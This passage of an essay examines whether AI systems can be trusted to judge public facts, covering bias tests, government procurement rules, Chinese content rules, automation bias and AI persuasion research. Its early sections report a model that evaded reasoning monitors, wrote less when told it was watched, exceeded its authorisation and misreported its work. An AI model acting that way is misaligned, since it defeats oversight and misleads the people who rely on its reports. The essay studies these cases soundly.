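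Testers could use matched tasks on public claims too. They might give an adviser two equally difficult questions with the same kind of data, one about the effects of a farm subsidy and one about the effects of regulating AI companies. If the adviser searched less thoroughly or made more mistakes on the second, the subject would be the likely explanation, though testers would need many such pairs to rule out chance.

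### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers run monitoring programs over this text to look for signs of deception. The programs can catch things that the final answer leaves out, such as a note that the evidence supports the opposite conclusion. This monitoring works only as long as the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer.

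In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence came from tests where researchers told the model to try. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra followed instructions to change its visible reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases for reasoning of a certain length, compared with 16.1 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also sometimes wrote less when researchers merely told it that it was being monitored.

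But OpenAI also reported in the same release that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, and that it produced roughly half as many of the more serious warnings in a simulation of over 54,000 internal programming tasks. The two findings are hard to combine because fewer warnings could come from a better-behaved model or from one whose misbehaviour is harder to detect. The stronger evidence for better behaviour comes from OpenAI's tests of what the model did, rather than what it wrote while doing it.

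Astra's design has added to the concern. It uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the computation can happen before any text appears. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were worried less about Astra's reasoning than about the precedent it sets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He called for an industry-wide standard on keeping reasoning readable.

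OpenAI shelved one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for its lack of candour. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, having planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in describing its work to users, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

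The decision suggests that a developer can detect some deception and will sometimes act on it even when that sets the developer back. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and judged the result. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026), the company also plans to keep using the same underlying model and to train it further by rewarding correct behaviour. This training should help where graders can compare the model's report with a log of its actions, but elsewhere they may reward reports that merely sound candid.

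These results show models giving misleading accounts of their own work, but none shows a model slanting its verdicts on public facts to serve a plan of its own. A superintelligence could presumably recognise more tests and control its written reasoning better, so clean results from testing it or reading its reasoning would be weaker evidence of honesty than they are for today's models. OpenAI is also investigating ways to monitor activity inside the network, which would not depend on what the model writes.

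### How Grok's instructions changed in 2025

An owner can slant a system without retraining it. Most chatbots receive a system prompt, standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message, and an employee can edit it in minutes. Outsiders know more about changes to Grok than to its rivals, partly because xAI has published many of Grok's prompts.

In February 2025 users discovered an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company removed the instruction. On 14 May Grok began replying to posts on unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a supposed persecution that Musk had often written about. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific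 response on a political topic. The company promised to review such changes more closely and began publishing Grok's prompts.

Musk, Grok's owner, openly wanted some of its answers changed. In June a user asked Grok whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, and Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly. Musk replied that this was objectively false, accused Grok of parroting the established media and said he was working on it.

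In early July xAI instructed Grok to treat subjective viewpoints in the media as biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a separate change to the software around the model, active for 16 hours, which had made Grok too ready to imitate extremist posts by users. The instructions xAI identified included ones to be blunt and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. A few sentences of instruction were enough to produce a result that probably nobody at xAI wanted.

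For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under different versions of its instructions. By 11 July, updates to those instructions had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Many of the questions concerned values, so the test measured a change in slant rather than a loss of accuracy.

The model can also pick up its owner's opinions without being told to. When xAI released Grok 4 that month, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI said that when the model was asked for its opinion, it reasoned that it should find out what xAI or Musk had said. The company changed the prompt to stop this.

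Publishing a prompt lets outsiders catch the crudest interference, and it would have exposed the February instruction immediately. But it can't reveal a slant introduced in training. It also doesn't settle who is accountable for a change, since in both February and May the company attributed the problem to an employee acting alone.

### What the American government asks of its suppliers

The United States has rules against slanted AI, but only for systems the government buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for large language models. "Truth-seeking" requires them to be truthful when users ask for facts, to put accuracy and objectivity first, and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them not to manipulate answers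 in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, and officials know his memorandum as M-26-04. Every supplier must hand over its policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more assurance, for example about a chatbot that will serve the public, may also ask for:

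- the system prompts, especially those that govern answers when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation
- the kinds of output that filters block
- the results and methods of tests for political bias
- any training done outside the United States, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules
- changes made by a reseller or other intermediary

Under the memorandum, agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

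Each agency judges for itself whether a supplier complies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), for example, contains a contract clause that requires suppliers to test for bias, disclose system prompts on request and give notice of changes likely to affect accuracy or neutrality. If the department reasonably finds a serious breach, it can demand a correction, then withhold payment or end the contract. The clause also requires suppliers to acknowledge that the system's outputs are advisory and do not replace human judgement in decisions with legal or other significant effects.

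In October 2026 the Pentagon issued templates for its own AI contracts. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's components may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, but compliance with the principles is mandatory. A supplier has 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* (2026).

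### The case for and against those rules

An agency that uses a chatbot to brief officials on the turnout law needs to know whether the chatbot has been prompted to ignore certain sources. Only the supplier knows this, so requiring it to disclose the prompt is a modest demand. There is also some evidence of political slant. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (Sun Media), in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), relayed a Washington Post analysis of about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43 per cent of the time and both sides 47 per cent, and never gave only the right-leaning view. Arguments on sensitive issues are different from verdicts on facts, but a conservative legislator would have reason to wonder whether the same slant affects both.

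The objections mostly concern the second principle and who enforces it. In August 2026, EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation, and three other groups asked the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, to remove the principles from its draft contract terms. They argued that nobody had defined "objectivity" or "historical accuracy" in terms developers could implement or measure, so officials would be free to decide that a model had failed. Developers might then alter their models to suit whichever administration was in office. In earlier comments, EFF (2026) and other groups had accused the administration of weaponising procurement to influence AI companies.

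The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, has a commercial interest in lighter duties, but some of its objections to the draft are technical. It points out that models produce probable answers and can't guarantee accurate ones, and that no setting makes a model "nonpartisan". The draft would also let the government test models against its own benchmarks and keep the methods secret unless it took action against the supplier. Secrecy would prevent developers from training models to pass the tests, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the tests are biased.

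The order's wording gives critics another reason for suspicion, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an ideological dogma and gives no example from the right. Vought omitted this phrase when he set out the principles, and the General Services Administration removed a similar one from its June draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That draft also requires the government to give suppliers written notice, an explanation and a chance to fix the problem before it can end a contract for breaking the principles. These are improvements, but the executive still decides what counts as a breach, and it will often be a party to the factual dispute. For example, an administration that sponsored a voter identification law would be judging whether an adviser's verdict on that law was neutral.

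The two principles can also conflict. Suppose two parties each make 100 checkable claims about elections, and 30 of the first party's and 15 of the second's are false. An accurate adviser will mark twice as many of the first party's claims false. An official who measured neutrality by comparing those totals would conclude that the adviser was biased, and a developer could even out the totals only by making the adviser less accurate.

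Prompt pairs, which the Energy Department's clause requires where feasible, offer a better test. A tester writes two versions of a claim with the same turnout figures, changing only which party passed the law. An adviser that answers "true" to one and "undecided" to the other has treated the parties differently without a factual reason. An adviser can pass without finding the parties equally truthful. The tester needs invented cases or carefully matched real ones, because a model may have information about a real party's law that justifies a different answer.

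The disclosure duties are therefore easier to defend than the power to punish a lack of neutrality. Officials can check that a company has supplied its system prompt without agreeing on what neutrality means, and the prompt would be just as useful to a later government of the other party.

### China's content rules

China regulates AI services offered to the public as well as those the state buys. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security or damages the country's image, along with false and harmful information. Providers must also improve the accuracy and reliability of what their systems generate. Services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security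 assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

An accompanying technical standard turns these rules into tests. A provider must build one bank of questions that its model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first bank and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a provider can't comply by having its model avoid politics altogether. The model's answers must also pass a separate check of their content.

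An official who applies the American principles might reward slant while claiming to remove it, but the principles do not list forbidden conclusions. The Chinese rules do, and a true statement can break them. An American company that refuses the terms loses government business, which may be a large loss, but it can still sell the same model to everyone else and fight the government in court. Sun Media reports that Anthropic sued after refusing to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its systems, and that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk during the dispute. A Chinese company that refuses its government's rules cannot lawfully offer its chatbot to the public in China.

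### The same question in another country or language

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. As expected, the Chinese models refused more often, and the answers they gave were shorter and more often inaccurate. The developer's country made more difference than whether the question was in Chinese or English. This suggests that training text was not the only cause, since all the developers use Chinese text that censors have already filtered.

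In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The finding fits the academic evidence, but the center belongs to a rival government and looked only for Chinese narratives. Someone other than the US government would need to test how often American models repeat misleading American narratives.

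Differences between models extend beyond China and censorship. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe thousands of political figures, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. Ratings differed between Western and non-Western models, among Western models, and between languages for the same model. This method can show that two models lean differently, but not which one leans away from the truth, because a favourable description can be accurate and the researchers had no neutral ratings for comparison.

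A government can also influence a foreign company's model without giving the company orders. Waight and colleagues, in *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), found text from Chinese state-coordinated media in training data for AI models. Training an open model on more of this text made its answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and commercial models gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English. A Chinese speaker in California may therefore get a more favourable account of Beijing than an English speaker gets from the same American chatbot.

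To deserve trust in many countries, an adviser would at least have to give the same verdict on the same factual claim, such as whether a law cut turnout, wherever and in whatever language people asked. Some differences would be legitimate, since "the government" means something different in Paris and in Delhi, and a claim about fairness might need to be judged by each country's legal standard. When a law forbids an answer, the adviser could say that it is withholding one and name the law. Users would then know to look elsewhere, though some governments would forbid the notice too.

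No company can promise this by itself, because governments control access to their citizens. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after it insulted President Erdoğan. A company facing such orders can comply, leave the country or risk punishment. If it complies everywhere, its adviser will differ from country to country under the same name. The American rules are meant to reveal some of this by letting agencies ask which changes a supplier made for other governments. The Business Software Alliance wants the General Services Administration to drop a similar duty from its draft, or limit it to systems that a company has specially modified at a foreign government's request.

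### Would rival systems keep one another honest?

A citizen who suspects one adviser can ask another with a different owner. This does little about errors the two share, such as those learned from the same web pages, but it can help against deliberate slant because rival owners have different things to hide. In the summer of 2025, Grok's critics could compare its answers with those of other chatbots, and the sudden change in Grok stood out.

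Rivals are most useful when one of them makes an admission against its owner's interest. Suppose country A's government falsified a casualty figure, or a critic says it did, and a reader asks two systems about it. The system from A confirms such claims 40 per cent of the time when they are true and 2 per cent of the time when they are false. The system from its rival, B, is eager to believe them and confirms 95 per cent of the true ones and 30 per cent of the false. By Bayes' rule, a confirmation from A's system multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

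0.40 ÷ 0.02 = 20,

while one from B's system multiplies them by only 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2. If the reader began with even odds, she should be about 95 per cent confident after hearing it from A's system and 76 per cent after hearing it from B's. A denial from A's system tells her much less. It multiplies the odds by 0.60 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.61, which lowers her confidence only from 50 to 38 per cent.

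To make use of this, she needs to know roughly which way each system leans and have access to both. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and a government that controls its citizens' advisers is unlikely to welcome foreign ones. Where people can choose freely, many will prefer the adviser that agrees with them, so sycophancy becomes a problem again and competition gives each political camp its own fact-checker.

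Openly published models give users another way to avoid an owner's control. Anyone with suitable computers can run DeepSeek's models without the company's filters, and people can retrain them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Its users avoided the Chinese restrictions but depended on Perplexity to choose which answers to correct.

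Competing AI systems can also share a slant, as they may on whether AI needs regulating. A large government buyer could create a shared slant by penalising the same answers from every supplier. In those cases a reader would learn more from one system whose owner has no stake in the question, such as a university's or a foreign public broadcaster's, than from five commercial ones. Every adviser has interests in some subjects, so the best one for checking a claim about a voting law may be a poor choice for checking a claim about the institution that runs that adviser.

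## What does reliance do to citizens and to human fact-checking?

A citizen can protect herself from a bad AI verdict by opening the sources behind it, asking a rival system and keeping her own reasons in mind. All of this takes time, which most AI users are trying to save.

### Who asks AI, and who believes it

The share of people in six countries who use generative AI at least once a week rose from 34 per cent in 2025 to 51 per cent in 2026, according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026). The figures come from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, which questioned 18,921 people in those six countries and three others in August and September. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 38 per cent had used AI to get information in the past week, up from 11 per cent in 2024. Eighteen per cent had used it to answer factual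 questions and 9 per cent for news. People also get AI answers without looking for them, and 57 per cent had seen one in a search engine.

Three-quarters of people who asked AI factual questions trusted the answers. But only 21 per cent of users said they turned to AI because it was more reliable than other sources, while 64 per cent said it was faster and easier.

Trust looks lower in a larger survey published in June, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 20 per cent of people trusted news from AI chatbots, with 44 per cent of chatbot users and 17 per cent of everyone else doing so. The wording may explain some of the gap between 44 per cent and three-quarters, because a person can trust the answers she has received without trusting chatbots' news in general. People who trust chatbots are also more likely to start using them, and using them may build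 trust, but a single survey can't separate these effects. A third of the people who get news from chatbots ask them whether a news source is reliable, so they rely on chatbots to check sources as well as to provide news.

In South Korea, the use of AI for news rose from 7 to 14 per cent in a year, while in the United States it stayed at 6 per cent, according to Al Jazeera's *الذكاء الاصطناعي وسيط إخباري جديد.. الثقة تحدد سرعة الانتشار* (2026). ECO gives 12 per cent for the United States from the later survey, but the two surveys had different samples and questions, so the figures don't show that American use doubled within months.

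Few people click through from a chatbot to the original news story. Across 27 countries, 4 per cent of respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often do so, compared with 19 per cent for search engines. This comparison understates how often chatbot users click through, because only 9 per cent of respondents got news from chatbots at all. The 4 per cent is roughly four in ten of those users.

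People may also overstate how often they check. In a British study described in Press Gazette's *Google may buy publishers time*, 37 per cent said they would click on at least one news link in Google's AI Mode, and 26 per cent said the same of ChatGPT. When the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, they clicked on a link inside Google's AI summary in about 1 per cent of the visits where a summary appeared.

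### Accepting wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. A parliamentary researcher might copy an AI's turnout figure into a briefing even though the official table on her desk gives a different one. She might also miss a mistake in the table because the AI's summary didn't mention it.

Expertise reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy dropped from 82 per cent to about 45 per cent when the suggestion was wrong.

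DeVerna and colleagues found something similar with news in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024). About 2,000 Americans judged political headlines, and some of them also saw ChatGPT's verdicts. ChatGPT recognised 90 per cent of the false headlines but called several true ones false and was unsure about most of the other true ones. People who saw its verdicts became less likely to believe the true headlines it had called false, and more likely to believe false ones it was unsure about. Overall, they got no better at telling true headlines from false. Today's models make fewer such mistakes, but people may be just as ready to accept the ones that remain.

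AI explanations can lead people to accept wrong answers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si and colleagues had 80 people check claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or a search engine. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the explanations saved time, but people relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. Giving people arguments for both sides reduced this problem but did not make them more accurate than people using the search engine. Steyvers and colleagues, in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

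Many chatbots now display some of their reasoning while they work. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this encourages deference because it resembles a person thinking carefully, and many users already assume that AI is cleverer than they are. Users often see only a summary by a smaller model, or a label such as "evaluating", which may not reflect how the system reached its answer. Lack and colleagues cite earlier work in which even a meaningless explanation increased trust, but they did not run their own experiment, and they accept that displayed reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference.

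They also want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all, which goes too far for public facts. A turnout table is useful evidence to a citizen who opens it, whether or not the model used it. The risk is that a list of plausible steps will persuade her that she doesn't need to open it.

Automation bias can do harm even when advice makes people more accurate on average. Suppose that citizens judging claims by themselves are right 70 per cent of the time. With an adviser, they are right 90 per cent of the time when it is right and 40 per cent of the time when it is wrong. If the adviser is right about 95 per cent of claims, the citizens' accuracy becomes

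0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%.

The average citizen is better off, but the adviser is wrong about one claim in 20. If those claims are no harder for people than the others, the share of citizens who believe the truth about them drops from 70 to 40 per cent, so a majority that would have been right is now wrong. If one of those claims decides an election, the gain on the other 19 may not make up for the error.

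### Do people lose the skill of checking?

Randomised experiments show that AI help can reduce how much people learn. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish school students, some of whom could use GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked without it.

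Both experiments tested people who were acquiring a skill, so they don't show that experts lose skills they already have. A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that experts might. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI system for spotting growths called adenomas. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use the system, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

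Rani and colleagues came closest to testing fact-checking itself, in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025). Over a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real and discussed their judgements with an AI system. They did 21 per cent better with its help, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new items had fallen by about 15 per cent. The group was small and the researchers compared participants with their own earlier scores, so boredom may have contributed to the decline.

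Weaker evidence points the same way. *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) found that among 666 people in Britain, those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking. This correlation may arise because people who dislike thinking hard use AI more. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 office workers, and those with more confidence in AI reported putting less critical thought into tasks they used it for. Putting less thought into a routine email does not necessarily mean a worker has lost any ability.

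A citizen may lose little by forgetting how to read an electoral register, much as people lost little when calculators replaced mental arithmetic. But someone must still be able to read it to tell when the AI is wrong, so it would be more serious if fact-checkers, statisticians and parliamentary researchers lost such skills. A good test of whether AI use erodes them would be to have half of a group of experienced fact-checkers work with AI for six months, then compare how well the two halves check claims without it.

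### What makes AI persuasive

An adviser can also change people's minds by arguing with them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular position, and rated it again. The researchers measured the conversation's effect as the difference between the participants' average final rating and that of a control group that had no such conversation.

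Conversations with two of OpenAI's models changed people's views 41 and 52 per cent more than a 200-word message from the same model did. Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common worry, never added more than one point.

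Giving people plenty of facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies the researchers tried. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and sent that reply. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o. A campaign therefore wouldn't need one of the largest models or its maker's cooperation.

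Hackenburg and colleagues then had an AI system with web access check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. They had first confirmed on a sample that its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81 per cent of the claims as more accurate than not. But the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

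An average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate. With the most persuasive combination of methods, it contained 22.1 claims, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose from about 0.9 to about 6.6.

The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to supply more and more evidence may run short of true claims.

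### Against the best human persuaders

In June 2026, some of the same researchers reported a contest at persuasion between AI and skilled people, which they have since extended. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, the persuaders argued for ten positions on British policy, while a control group chatted with GPT-4o about non-political topics.

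To give the humans a good chance, the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the policies, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Many then came back for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, during which they could see what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
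|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI beat human debaters mostly by writing more. It sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

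People were bad at noticing when these claims were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's feeling that the other party had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims made people feel they had learned a lot, just as accurate ones did. A citizen who is sure she would notice her adviser misleading her is probably mistaken.

AI could also persuade people to donate money. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, Claude increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

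Most of the change in opinion faded. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the newer study, which followed people for five to ten months, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to decide many votes months later, but consulting the same adviser every week could renew the effect each time.

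The participants were also paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes discussing politics with a stranger. Few voters would choose to do that, though many already chat with AI about other things.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello and two colleagues asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

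Follow-up work suggests that people changed their minds mainly because of the evidence. When Costello and others told the model to argue without facts, its arguments had little effect. Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to a human expert, and the conversations were about equally persuasive, so people were not simply deferring to a machine.

It is surprising that this effect lasted when those in the policy experiments faded. One possible reason is that the model addressed each person's own evidence. Someone who learns that steel weakens long before it melts can't easily return to her old argument about the Twin Towers, whereas an opinion about rail fares doesn't depend on a single fact.

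In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether AI could promote conspiracy theories as well as refute them. In conversations with 2,724 Americans, GPT-4o argued either for or against a theory the participant was unsure about. A version without safeguards raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version did much the same. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theories more favourably than the one that argued against them. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became far worse at promoting the theories. A later conversation correcting the falsehoods also reversed the increase in belief.

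The outcome therefore depends on which side the AI argues for and whether it has to stick to accurate claims. Both depend on whoever trains and instructs it. The person talking to it has little influence, because she is easily persuaded either way and can't reliably spot the falsehoods.

A rule that an AI adviser must be accurate favours the truth most when the facts strongly support one side, as they do about the Moon landings. It would help less with the turnout law, because an adviser could mention only the states where turnout rose after such a law, get every number right and still leave a citizen with a false belief. To prevent that, the adviser's instructions would also have to require it to present the best evidence against its own conclusion.

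### Who pays for the facts AI uses?

AI systems depend on people to find and publish facts. If a county closes a third of its polling stations, an AI system can mention it only if the county published the list or a reporter asked for it. Full Fact's tests showed that chatbots also use fact-checkers' articles. If AI takes readers and income away from reporters and fact-checkers, it could weaken the sources that make it accurate and that others use to check it.

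There is good evidence that AI answers use this work, and some evidence that they take readers away from it. In the Pew study, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits when Google showed an AI summary and 15 per cent when it didn't. Google shows summaries for particular kinds of question, so the summary may not have caused the whole difference. ECO reports that in the Reuters Institute's autumn survey, the share of AI users who said they used search engines less was 13 percentage points higher than the share who said they used them more. For news sites, the difference was only three points. Santamato (2026), in *El uso de la IA para acceder a las noticias está creciendo*, cites an earlier forecast from the institute that AI summaries would cut web traffic by 43 per cent within three years.

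The evidence on lost income comes mainly from publishers, who know their own accounts but also want AI companies to pay them. *Türkiye'de haber için yapay zeka sohbet robotu kullananların oranı yüzde 14'e çıktı* (2026) reports that Erica Osher, an executive at the American broadcaster NPR, said AI answers built on news reports cost publishers advertising revenue and weaken their relationship with readers. The Slovak newspaper Dennik N, which has many loyal subscribers, blocks AI companies' bots as far as it can. EUobserver, whose chief executive also runs Dennik N's digital business, wants to appear in AI answers so that new readers discover it. If the newspapers with the best reporting tend to block bots, chatbots will have to rely on worse sources.

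Professional fact-checking has declined, but mostly for a reason other than reliance on AI. In January 2025 Meta, which had paid independent organisations to check posts on Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end the programme in the United States. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checkers were politically biased. According to an opinion article in The Jakarta Post, other platforms followed, voluntary funding vanished and the fact-checking community shrank. "Vanished" is probably too strong. The Reporters' Lab at Duke University counted 443 active fact-checking projects worldwide in 2025, about 2 per cent fewer than the year before, although a project can lose most of its staff and still count as active. AI may have given platforms a cheap substitute that made human fact-checkers easier to drop, but Meta replaced its American programme with notes written by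 users.

Nobody has yet shown that the loss of human reporting or fact-checking has made AI verdicts less accurate, and this would be hard to show while models are improving for other reasons. Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, describes how public knowledge could become a "recursive byproduct" of AI as systems that learn from what people have already written shape more of what people read and write. He argues that this knowledge would miss what people know but have never written down, and preferences they have not yet expressed.

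A superintelligence might avoid some of this by doing its own reporting. It could request the list of closed polling stations from every county and telephone the clerks who didn't reply. It could create a better record than the local press did. But it would then have both gathered and judged the evidence, so a citizen who wanted to check its verdict would need someone else who had spoken to the clerks.

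Publishers and regulators are trying to change who pays. The Guardian's director of public policy, Tami Hoffman, wants licensing deals with AI companies to cover payment, control, attribution and permission. Press Gazette reports that Britain's competition authority has ordered Google to let publishers limit AI use of their work without being penalised in ordinary search results. Google responded by combining several AI features into a single opt-out, so publishers can't refuse one and keep the others. None of this directly helps a fact-checking charity that gives its articles away, because it has little to sell except the work of writing new ones.

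### Could a society lose its way of settling facts?

Some writers on superintelligence fear "epistemic collapse", in which a society could lose any shared way of deciding what is true. They imagine AI making a century's worth of discoveries in a decade, so that people would have to give up basic beliefs faster than they could learn which advisers deserved their trust. Some people would accept whatever AI told them, others would reject all of it, and many would choose the adviser that made them most comfortable. Elections would continue, but voters would no longer agree on what counted as evidence about the government's record.

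William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whose *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) popularised the idea of a compressed century, are more hopeful. They expect that AI could help people reason by checking facts and arguments and by making forecasts, and that an AI adviser could earn trust through a good track record. Earning that trust may take less time than pessimists think. A human forecaster needs years to make 3,000 predictions, but an AI system can make that many in a day, and many of them could be about events in the next few weeks. Most political questions also don't depend on revolutionary discoveries. For example, a breakthrough in physics wouldn't change how hard it is to tell whether a law cut turnout, and ballots would still be evidence.

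Opponents could also agree on how to test an adviser before they know which of them its verdicts will favour. Supporters and critics of the identification law might both accept a trial with planted turnout effects this year, but would be much less likely to agree on one after the adviser had ruled on the law.

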